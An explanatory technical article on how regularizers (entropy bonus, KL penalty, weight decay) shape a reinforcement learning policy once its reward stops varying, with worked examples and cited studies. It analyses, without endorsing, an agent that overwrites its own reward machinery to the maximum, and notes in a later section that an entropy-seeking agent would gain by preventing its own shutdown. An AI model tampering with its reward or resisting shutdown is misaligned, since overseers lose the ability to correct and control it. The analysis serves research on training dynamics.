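# What regularizers do to a reinforcement learning policy once its reward is constant

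## The training update and what is left of it when reward is constant

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-reward behavior more likely. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the neural network itself, and the situation is a prompt. The network writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often a small program checks the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

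Besides reward, training usually includes *regularizers*, terms that depend on the policy or its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) but not on the task reward. An *entropy bonus* favors spreading probability over more actions. A *KL penalty* keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight a little at each training step. These terms usually make only small corrections while good outcomes still earn more reward than bad ones. When every outcome earns the same reward, the reward no longer favors any behavior, and most of the remaining change in the policy comes from the regularizers.

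### A policy with two actions

One situation and two actions, A and B, are enough to compute everything by hand. A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of choosing A:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely. Suppose training began at $p = 0.6$ ($\theta = 0.41$) and has reached $p = 0.9$ ($\theta = 2.20$). The starting policy is the *reference policy*, a fixed earlier policy that training compares with the current one. For a language model, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

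*Entropy* measures how random the policy is:

$$H = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, which is the maximum, 0.33 at $p = 0.9$, and zero for a policy that always does the same thing. *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference probability $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ this comes to 0.23, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Weight decay needs no formula of this kind. It multiplies $\theta$ by a number slightly below one, which here moves $p$ toward 0.5. (In a network with billions of weights, the effect on behavior is much harder to read off.)

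The last quantity is the *advantage*, which is an outcome's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of comparable outcomes. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the policy averages 0.9, so A's advantage is 0.1 and B's is −0.9. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. The *reward gradient* is the part of the update that comes from these advantages.

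### One full loss

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from the policy's own samples. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With eight responses, seven right and one wrong, the right ones get 0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. Training then maximizes

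$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\;-\;\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;+\;\tau H(\pi_\theta).$$

The loss is $-J$. Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clipping limits how much a single batch can gain by pushing that ratio away from one. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\tau$ set the strength of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Weight decay stands outside $J$. The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, applies it directly:

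$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta u,$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, and $u$ the direction that the optimizer computes from the gradient of $J$.

Few published recipes use every term. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, writes its objective with both KL and entropy terms and sets the entropy coefficient to 0.001. *PowerAtlas* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to schedule power plants and data centers, sets the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and the entropy coefficient to zero. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the KL penalty because it held back later gains, but keeps an entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses neither term. The update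 that remains when reward is constant therefore depends on the run's configuration.

### What a constant reward removes

If eight responses to one prompt all score 1, their mean is 1, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. This is called a *zero-variance group*. Jiang and colleagues prove that both quantities inside the minimum in the clipped objective are then zero for every token and every value of $\rho$, so the reward term and its gradient are exactly zero. Without the constant $\delta$, the formula for the advantage would give zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that implementations then set the advantage to zero explicitly.

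In GRPO, the reward term is the same when all eight responses score 0 as when all eight succeed.

With right-or-wrong scoring, the reward term switches off abruptly instead of fading. He, Sun and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to $G\sigma^2/(\sigma+\delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They interpret this as a signal that fades as $\sigma$ shrinks, but among eight binary rewards the smallest nonzero $\sigma$ is 0.33. Since $\delta$ is typically around a millionth, the sum is practically eight for any group with both right and wrong answers, even if only one is wrong. The signal does fade gradually when the advantages are not divided by $\sigma$, because Wang and colleagues prove that the reward gradient is then at most proportional to $\sigma$.

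A plain policy gradient without a baseline behaves differently. It multiplies the raw reward by the gradient of the log-probability of whatever the policy did, $r\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)$. If $r$ is always 1, the average over the policy's own outputs is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The estimated gradient is zero only on average. In the two-action policy at $p = 0.9$, each draw of A contributes +0.1 and each draw of B contributes −0.9. Eight draws are all A 43% of the time, which gives an estimated gradient of +0.1. Seven A's and one B (38% of the time) give −0.025, and six A's and two B's (15%) give −0.15. Each update raises the probability of whichever action was drawn more often than expected.

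These random pushes don't cancel out over a run. Wang and colleagues analyze the idealized case of independent updates with mean zero and constant variance $v$. After $T$ steps, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is $\eta^2Tv$, so the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the two-action policy, the variance isn't constant, because the noise shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Subtracting a baseline equal to the constant reward removes the noise completely, and GRPO does this by subtracting the group's average reward.

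### What remains

For the two-action policy, with plain expected reward in place of the GRPO term, the full gradient fits on one line:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\Big[(r_A-r_B)-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\tau\theta\Big].$$

When the rewards are equal, $r_A - r_B$ is zero and the other terms are unchanged. With $\beta = \tau = 0.001$ and $p = 0.9$, the remaining terms come to about −0.00036, compared with +0.09 when A's reward is 1 and B's is 0. The regularizers are about 250 times weaker than the reward gradient was, but it no longer opposes them. Weight decay also continues, as does the optimizer's momentum, a running average of past gradients. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the contribution of old reward gradients to that average shrinks by a tenth each step, so about a third of it is left after ten steps.

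Measurements on language models are consistent with this account. Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six equal buckets by how much reward varied between responses, and measured the size of each part of the gradient. The reward part grew with reward variance, while the combined KL and entropy part was flat across all six buckets. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) selects zero-variance mathematics problems using 512 attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and likewise reports that the KL term dominates the update.

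Under the full loss above, a zero-variance group can still produce an update, though some papers say it cannot. *AAPO* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that near-zero advantages mean no parameter updates, but its gradient analysis omits the KL term. That conclusion holds when $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both zero, apart from weight decay and momentum.

Most real batches contain both zero-variance groups and groups whose rewards vary. If half the groups have zero variance, they contribute nothing to the reward term but still count in the average, so that term is half what it would be if rewards varied in every group. The KL and entropy terms still act on all the groups, so the run behaves roughly as if $\beta$ and $\tau$ had doubled. He, Liu and colleagues warn that this hidden increase in the regularizers' relative weight can destabilize training, so they drop zero-variance groups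 from the batch.

### Constant everywhere, or constant where the policy goes

Two different situations produce zero advantages. Reward may be *constant everywhere*, meaning it is the same whatever the policy does, as when A and B both earn 1. Or it may be *constant where the policy goes*, meaning it is the same for everything the policy now does, though other behavior would score differently. For example, suppose A earns 1, B earns 0, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.999. Then 99.2% of groups of eight contain only A's, and these groups look exactly as they would if B also earned 1.

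If reward is constant everywhere, no reward gradient opposes the regularizers however far the policy moves, so they alone determine where it ends up. If reward is constant only on the outputs the policy currently produces, moving toward B makes B appear in more groups, and each such failure brings the reward gradient back. At $p = 0.9$, about 57% of groups would contain at least one B. Anyone who treats the second case as the first will therefore predict far too much loss of trained behavior.

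The value of the constant also matters. With binary scoring, any change in reward caused by drift must be a decrease if the policy always earns 1 and an increase if it always earns 0.

One training run can contain both situations. A checker that checks only the final answer gives terse and careful correct solutions the same reward, so reward is constant everywhere with respect to style, although wrong answers still receive less.

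Successful training tends to make reward constant across the responses a policy produces. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone interfaces, groups covered a wide range of average rewards and spreads before training. Afterwards, low-variance groups dominated, and they clustered most heavily near an average reward of 1. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual prompts from one pass through the data to the next. For most of training, a prompt whose responses were all correct stayed that way on the next pass with probability above 0.8 in single-turn tasks and above 0.9 in multi-turn ones.

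A single zero-variance group is also weak evidence that reward is constant in either sense. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $s$, all $G$ responses in a group receive the same reward with probability $s^G+(1-s)^G$. At $s = 0.9$, the policy still fails one time in ten, but this probability is 66% for groups of four and 43% for groups of eight.

### Rewards that look constant and aren't

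Training compares returns, meaning the total reward over each episode, so a fixed reward per step is not a constant reward if episodes vary in length. At +1 per step, the return equals the number of steps. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this problem in a task where the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The task has one version that pays +1 at every step, where the agent gains by prolonging the episode, and another that pays −1, where it gains by ending it.

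The same bias appears in larger experiments. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents on rewards that a second network generates by comparing their behavior with an expert's. When those rewards were always positive, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment and the agents failed to learn the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes fixing this by giving the state after the end of an episode its own reward and counting it in the return. If that state also gave the fixed reward $c$ at every step forever, then with a discount factor $\gamma$ every episode would return $c/(1-\gamma)$ regardless of length, and the reward really would be constant.

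This problem doesn't arise for language models that receive one score per response, but it may for agents that act over many steps. The box-pushing puzzle in *RAGEN-2* subtracts 0.1 per action. If no box reaches a target, two failed attempts of six and ten actions score −0.6 and −1.0, so rewards in the group vary even though neither attempt solved the puzzle.

A learned critic can also make the update favor one action when both earn the same reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and supplies the baseline. Suppose A and B both lead to a final reward of 1, but the critic estimates 0.95 after A and 0.85 after B. If the algorithm computes advantages from the critic's estimate for the next state, A's advantage is 0.10 higher than B's. At $p = 0.9$ this produces a gradient of 0.009 toward A, about 25 times the regularizers' pull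 in the earlier example, and it lasts until the critic learns that both values are 1. If the algorithm uses the full observed return instead, the critic only supplies the baseline for the current state. Its error is then the same for both actions, so it adds noise to the gradient but averages out to zero.

There is little direct evidence on critic errors under constant reward. Wang and colleagues report substantial reward-term gradients on prompts whose reward variance is near zero, which is what an imperfect critic would produce. But they don't trace those gradients to the critic, and elsewhere they describe the same gradients as nearly vanishing, so the size of the effect is unclear.

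### How common zero-variance groups are

Zero-variance groups are routine in current language-model training and have been measured on several kinds of task. He, Sun and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, how often every response in a group fails and how often every response succeeds. *Selective Rollout* (2026) follows an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and Liu and colleagues trained two models to call software tools. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the number of prompts that the model's developers discarded because all four sampled responses scored the same.

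| Source | Setting | Share with no reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| He, Sun and colleagues | Mathematics, 0.5B–14B models | 28–45% |
| *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* | Qwen3-0.6B | 50% (36% all wrong, 14% all correct) |
| *Selective Rollout* | ALFWorld agent | 42% on average, between 10% and 90% by iteration |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 3B and 4B models | About 80% |
| *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* | Four responses per prompt | 74% mathematics, 70% video, 58% multimodal, 44% image and text |

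(The 28–45% range comes with a small ambiguity. The text speaks of training batches, but the metric counts groups within a batch.)

Choosing prompts carefully doesn't eliminate the problem. Liu and colleagues removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from their single-turn data, but only about a fifth of the remaining prompts gave any reward signal. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* steered training toward harder prompts, which cut all-correct groups from 14.1% to 6.8% but raised all-wrong groups from 35.9% to 41.5%, so the share of mixed groups grew by only 1.7 percentage points. These figures can't be used to rank the methods or the tasks, since group size and prompt difficulty both change the share a lot.

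The share of zero advantages can fall or rise over a run. In ALFWorld it fell slowly, as an agent that had mostly failed began to succeed some of the time. Xiong and colleagues saw it rise in mathematics, where steps with nearly 100% zero advantages became more frequent late in training. Those steps are the closest ordinary training comes to a reward that is constant across a whole batch.

### An agent that fixes its own reward

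An agent could also make its own reward constant. If it had access to the machinery that computes its reward, it might set the value to the maximum, after which every action would score the same. Some people expect such an agent to go idle because it has nothing left to gain.

The loss supports only part of that expectation. It implies that the reward gradient disappears, but the policy still assigns a probability to every action, so the agent keeps behaving as it learned to in earlier training. If updates continue, the regularizers go on changing that behavior.

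How the agent fixed the reward also matters. A permanent overwrite makes reward constant everywhere, but if the agent has to keep resetting the value, reward is constant only in the states the policy visits, and it will fall if the policy drifts and stops resetting it. If the maximum arrives at every time step, the return also grows with the length of the episode, as in the +1 version of the *DERAIL* task. Training would then favor whatever keeps the episode running, and sitting idle would do as well as anything else only if it didn't end the episode.

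## What an entropy bonus does when nothing opposes it

With a constant reward, an entropy bonus makes the policy more random, and no reward gradient opposes this. The result depends on how the training program counts entropy. Many programs compute it separately in each state and ignore how an action changes the states that follow. Agents trained this way drift toward choosing actions uniformly at random in every state. Other programs add entropy to the return, so an action is also credited for the randomness it makes possible later. Agents trained only on this kind of entropy have learned to find food, avoid a predator and stay upright.

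### A bonus added in each state

The technical word for a situation is a *state*. Take a single state with $K$ actions and give each action $a$ its own adjustable number $\theta_a$, known as a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

A language model's last layer does the same thing, with one logit per token. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze gradient ascent on expected reward plus $\tau$ times entropy in this setting. Written out for one logit, their update is

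$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\pi_a\Big[(r_a-\tau\ln\pi_a)-\sum_b \pi_b\,(r_b-\tau\ln\pi_b)\Big].$$

The quantity $-\ln\pi_a$ is the action's *surprise*, which is large for rare actions. An action's logit rises if its reward plus $\tau$ times its surprise is above the policy's average of that sum, and falls if it is below.

Now set every reward to the same constant $c$. It appears once in the first term and once in the average, because the probabilities add up to 1, so it cancels. The average surprise is the entropy $H$, which leaves

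$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\tau\,\pi_a\,(-\ln\pi_a - H).$$

Actions with above-average surprise gain probability, and those with below-average surprise lose it. The policy stops changing only when all actions are equally surprising, which means that each has probability $1/K$. Mei and colleagues reach the same result by looking at the optimum, since the best policy under their objective is $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\tau)$, which is uniform when all rewards are equal. The coefficient $\tau$ changes how fast the policy becomes uniform, but any positive value leads to the same end point.

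We can also use that formula to judge how close to constant a reward has to be. Suppose $\tau = 0.001$ and A earns slightly more than B. If the gap is 0.01, the final policy still picks A 99.995% of the time. With a gap of 0.001 this falls to 73%, and with a gap of 0.0001 to 52%. So reward is effectively constant when its differences are small compared with $\tau$. These figures are for plain expected reward; GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies small differences. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the final policy almost always picks A, even if the current policy picks A so often that most groups show no difference in reward. In that case the bonus can even out the probabilities of equally good actions, but it can't shift much probability to worse ones.

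The policy approaches uniform unevenly. With three actions at probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the logits move at −0.227, +0.185 and +0.042, in units of $\eta\tau$. The runner-up's logit rises more than four times as fast as the rarest action's, so at first the rarest action becomes even less likely relative to the runner-up. If a language model's logits behaved the same way, the bonus would first make the model use plausible alternatives more often, and only later make it produce nonsense.

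### How long it takes with two actions

In the earlier two-action policy, the single weight $\theta$ that sets $p$, the probability of A, is a logit. Call it $z$ here. The slope of the entropy with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives the update:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\tau\,p(1-p)\,z.$$

A near-certain policy moves slowly despite its large $z$, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $z$ grows. Going from $p = 0.9$ to $p = 0.99$ roughly doubles $z$, from 2.2 to 4.6, but cuts $p(1-p)$ from 0.09 to 0.0099, so the logit moves at less than a quarter of the speed. The logit moves fastest at about $p = 0.82$.

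For small steps, the number of updates between two values of $z$ is

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta\tau}\int_{z_{\text{end}}}^{z_{\text{start}}}\frac{dz}{p(1-p)\,z},$$

which gives these times:

| Probability of A | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.99 | about 148/($\eta\tau$) |
| 0.99 to 0.9 | about 26/($\eta\tau$) |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | about 10/($\eta\tau$) |
| 0.6 to 0.51 | about 9/($\eta\tau$) |

With a learning rate of 1 and $\tau = 0.001$, the policy takes about 26,000 steps to go from 0.99 to 0.9 and another 10,000 to reach 0.6. A reward gap of 1 between A and B would raise it from 0.9 to 0.99 in about 95 steps. Drift from this bonus is much slower than the learning it undoes, and slowest for the behaviors where the policy is most certain. An observer could easily miss the drift in a near-certain policy during the first thousand steps after its reward goes flat.

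(If A and B have separate logits, as in the general formula above, the gap between them closes twice as fast and all these times halve.)

Mei and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of actions. Under constant reward, each update shrinks the logits' distance from equality by a fraction of at least $\eta\tau$ times the probability of the rarest action. They also show that this probability never falls below some positive constant, so the policy approaches uniform exponentially in the long run. But the guaranteed shrinkage is small when some action is very rare. The proofs also assume exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples.

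The slow start comes from the plain gradient rather than from entropy itself. The *natural policy gradient* rescales each update to account for how strongly the weights affect the probabilities. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) gives its update with an entropy bonus. For one state and a constant reward, this update raises every probability to the power $1-\eta\tau$ and renormalizes. That multiplies $z$ by $1-\eta\tau$ at every step, however certain the policy is. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 then takes about $0.7/(\eta\tau)$ steps, less than the $1.7/(\eta\tau)$ needed to go from 0.9 to 0.6. So the figures in the table are good for intuition but shouldn't be applied to a run with a different optimizer.

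### What uniform means for a language model

A language model's vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens. A uniform policy gives each one a probability of 0.001% at every position, whatever the prompt. Its output is a string of unrelated word fragments, symbols and pieces of code in many languages. The chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is $10^{-50}$. The token that ends the response is as unlikely as any other, so with a limit of 1,000 tokens, about 99% of responses reach the limit. The entropy is 11.5 per token, compared with 0.33 for the two-action policy at $p = 0.9$.

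Reaching a uniform policy could take an extremely long time. When $K$ separate logits are already close to equal, each update removes only a fraction $\eta\tau/K$ of the remaining differences between them, and that fraction is 50,000 times smaller for this vocabulary than for two actions. This figure isn't a forecast for a network, because the same weights produce the logits for every prompt, and a change that flattens the output for one prompt can flatten it for many others. The policy may also stop short of uniform, since a KL penalty pulls it back toward its reference and some programs adjust $\tau$ to hold entropy at a chosen target.

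### Entropy counted in the return

Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats entropy as something the agent collects along the way, like reward. With zero task reward, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An action now matters for two reasons: it contributes to the randomness of the current choice, and it leads to states where more or less randomness is available.

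Consider one step of lookahead. From the starting state, going left leads to a state with a single option and going right leads to a state with four, after which the episode ends. The best the agent can do after going left is an entropy of zero, and after going right it is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If $q$ is the probability of going right and there is no discounting, the total entropy is

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)+q\ln 4.$$

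Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/(1-q) = 4$, so the agent goes right 80% of the time. There are five paths, one through the left state and four through the right, and this policy takes each 20% of the time. The total entropy is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, compared with 1.39 for an agent that picks left and right equally often. The coefficient $\tau$ multiplies every term in the derivative, so it again drops out.

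The preference becomes much stronger with a longer horizon. If going right gives the agent four options at each of two successive steps, the odds are 16 to 1. With five such steps they are 1,024 to 1, and the agent goes right 99.9% of the time. An objective that rewards only randomness can therefore produce almost deterministic choices when the alternative is a dead end.

A bonus computed state by state would leave the first choice at 50%. The formal difference is small enough to miss when reading code. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The two objectives are

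$$\sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\,H(\pi(\cdot|s)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\,H(\pi(\cdot|s)).$$

On the left, the program treats the states the previous policy visited as fixed and only makes the choices in them more random. On the right, the policy also gains by changing which states it visits.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, use this distinction to criticize A3C, an older algorithm with a state-by-state bonus. Because $d_{\text{old}}$ changes after each update, A3C is always climbing a slightly different objective, and they believe it may never settle. For the version with $d_\pi$, they prove that the problem is convex when one writes it in terms of how often each state and action occur, which gives a guarantee of convergence. Constant reward removes most of their worry about A3C. The uniform policy maximizes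 the entropy of every state at once, so it stays the target however the weights $d_{\text{old}}$ shift. (States that the policy never visits have zero weight, and there the bonus does nothing directly.)

The two versions can be hard to tell apart in ordinary training. Neu and colleagues compared them in a small maze with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, and the average reward was very similar. This is only one toy problem, but the result fits the theory, because while rewards differ, both bonuses are corrections to the same main signal. Once the rewards become equal, one version leads to a random walk and the other to a preference for open-ended states.

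Many tasks lie in between, with several policies tied for the highest reward and the rest below. For these tasks, Müller and Cayci (2024) show in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that when the return includes entropy, the best policy approaches the highest-entropy policy among those tied as $\tau$ goes to zero. Its shortfall from the highest reward shrinks exponentially in $1/\tau$. (They measure entropy relative to a reference policy, so this holds when the reference is uniform.) If every policy earns the same reward, all of them are tied and the entropy term alone determines which policy is best.

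Language-model programs usually compute the bonus token by token over responses they have already sampled, which is the state-by-state version. Counting entropy in the return instead would mainly affect response length. Every position offers the same vocabulary, so every token leads to the same options except the end token, which leads to none. The policy with the most entropy over whole responses gives every possible response the same probability, and nearly all possible responses have the maximum length. With 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, this policy would stop before the limit about 0.001% of the time, against about 1% for the policy that is uniform at each position. Both versions eventually produce gibberish, but their effects on length would differ much earlier, because a return that includes future entropy favors delaying the end token from the first update.

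### Agents that maximize only future entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents with no task reward. The agents' return is the discounted sum of two entropies, one for the choice of action and one for the next state, with adjustable weights. They call this the *maximum occupancy principle*. Most of their experiments give the next-state entropy zero weight, which makes the objective the same as soft actor-critic's with the reward set to zero. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual picture by treating rewarding states only as a means to keep living and exploring.

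In most of the environments the agents can die, after which the only action they can ever take is "stay". The dead state offers no entropy, so its value is zero, and the agents learn to avoid it for the same reason the agent in the lookahead example goes right.

The simplest environment is a grid of four rooms, each five squares by five with food in one corner. An agent has up to nine actions (eight directions and staying put). It loses one unit of energy per step, gains some at a food source and dies at zero. The researchers compared three agents:

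- an entropy agent with no reward;
- a survival agent, paid 1 for every step it is alive plus a tiny extra amount for reaching food;
- a random walker that picks uniformly among the available actions.

According to the preprint of the same title, by Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), episodes lasted up to 50,000 steps. The survival agent took a random action 45% of the time, the highest rate at which it still lived as long as the entropy agent. This makes the comparison fairly demanding, since the survival agent's behavior also has plenty of randomness.

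The entropy agent stored up energy and traveled through all four rooms, and it visited every square unless food was scarce. The survival agent spent most of its time around one food source. The random walker starved before it had covered much of the grid.

A state-by-state entropy bonus leads to the random walker's policy when nothing opposes it. The random walker chooses as randomly as possible at every step, but it accumulates less entropy over its lifetime than the entropy agent because it doesn't live long. The entropy agent gives up some randomness when it has to. When it had little energy left, it headed for food with little or no variation in its route.

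In a second environment, the agent is a mouse that shares a grid with a cat, an obstacle, one food source and a home that the cat can't enter. The entropy agent often lured the cat around the obstacle and then went for the unguarded food, circling clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A survival agent also learned to lure the cat away, but it circled mostly in one direction, up to 90% of the time. In a third environment, a cart balances a pole, and the episode effectively ends if the pole tips past 36 degrees or the cart hits the edge. The survival agent held the pole nearly upright, while the entropy agent swung it from side to side.

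In these three environments the researchers computed the best policy directly from the known rules, without a neural network or learning from experience. In a fourth experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with a reward of zero. They trained five agents this way, each for 300 rounds of 10,000 steps. The robots learned to stand and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. Robots with similar lifetimes that were rewarded for survival made much shorter trips, and their most common speed was close to zero. When the researchers added an energy supply and a food source, the robots trained with only the entropy bonus went straight to the food and then wandered off in varied directions.

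The newest experiment makes food uncertain. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, placed an agent on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. It can tell whether a source holds food only by standing on it, so it has to plan with probabilities. The entropy agent kept switching between the two sources. The researchers compared it with two other kinds of agent that work without a conventional reward. *Active inference* agents seek information and states they are set up to prefer, and *empowerment* agents seek control over what they will observe. Both mostly stayed near one source. An agent without a conventional reward can therefore settle into a narrow routine or range widely, depending on what replaces the reward. (Moreno-Bote is an author of both the earlier and the newer study, so this evidence comes largely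 from one research group.)

### Does an agent without a varying reward go idle?

These experiments are good evidence against the general claim that constant reward makes an agent idle. The entropy agents all had zero task reward everywhere, and they moved around more than the agents that could earn task reward. A state-by-state entropy bonus doesn't lead to idleness either. In an open square of the four-room grid, staying put is one of nine actions, so a uniform policy picks it 11% of the time.

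The survival agent more closely resembles an agent that has set its own reward to the maximum at every time step, since both receive a fixed amount per step for as long as they keep running. It also came nearest to idling. It stayed near the food, kept the pole still and, when controlling a robot, often barely moved, but it kept doing what was needed to stay alive. If such an agent also had entropy in its return, the fixed reward would strengthen its preference for long episodes, and the entropy term would determine which of the equally safe behaviors it chose. It would probably behave much like the entropy agent, but more cautiously.

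However, the researchers trained these agents from scratch or solved for the best policy directly, rather than starting from a policy that had already learned a task. The results therefore show which policy the objective leads to, but not how a trained policy would get there. At a typical $\tau$, that could take a great many updates, and the policy would keep much of its trained behavior in the meantime.

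The more serious objection is that the lively behavior depends on which entropy the agent counts. An apparently harmless change is to penalize KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding entropy. In a state with $n$ available actions,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = H(\pi)-\ln n.$$

The extra term cancels the advantage of having many options. In the lookahead example, the state with four options is now worth $\ln 4-\ln 4 = 0$, the same as the state with one, and the agent goes right 50% of the time. A uniform policy scores zero everywhere, including after death, so staying alive doesn't raise the agent's score. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran this agent in the four rooms, it died very quickly.

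They point out that defining the uniform policy over the same fixed list of actions in every state, dead or alive, restores the old behavior. Death then carries a penalty of $\ln 9$ at every step forever. They find this hard to justify, because it assigns probability to actions that a dead agent can't take. But it also shows how much their own result depends on a modeling choice. The agents avoid death because the designers gave the dead state only one action. If a dead agent could still choose among nine actions that all did nothing, its entropy would be as high as anywhere else and it would have no reason to avoid that state.

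Giving weight to next-state entropy changes the behavior again. In one test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action moved the agent to a random neighboring square. Agents spent more time in that room the more weight they gave to next-state entropy. Agents that planned further ahead spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. In another test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when only its own actions counted, and nearly always when the pet's movements counted equally.

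In ordinary training, the program usually assigns zero future value when an episode ends. The entropy of a choice among discrete actions is never negative, so under this convention, including entropy in the return favors keeping the episode going. If the program treated shutdown as the end of an episode, an agent that could prevent its own shutdown would gain by doing so. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, entropy can be negative when the policy is precise enough. A longer episode then lowers the return, so the entropy term can favor ending early.

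## What a KL penalty does when nothing opposes it

When reward is constant everywhere, nothing opposes a KL penalty's pull toward the reference policy. In theory, a policy that trains for long enough ends up behaving like the reference again, at least on the prompts it trains on. For most language models, that means losing what reinforcement learning added. In practice, some common implementations of the penalty produce a different pull or, in one case, no pull.

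### The reference policy as the end point

If every response earns the same reward $c$, the objective is

$$J = c-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so the reference policy is the only maximum, for any positive $\beta$. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive the general rule, which is that the best policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to

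$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A constant reward multiplies every probability by the same factor, and the factor cancels because probabilities have to add up to 1. (When rewards vary, the factor favors responses that score higher.)

In the two-action policy, the KL penalty moves $p$ from 0.9 back to the reference value of 0.6, while an entropy bonus would move it to 0.5. For a language model, the two end points differ much more. A uniform policy produces gibberish, while the reference writes as well as the model did before reinforcement learning. Because the text stays fluent as the policy returns to the reference, the loss of skills learned in reinforcement learning is easy to miss unless someone tests them.

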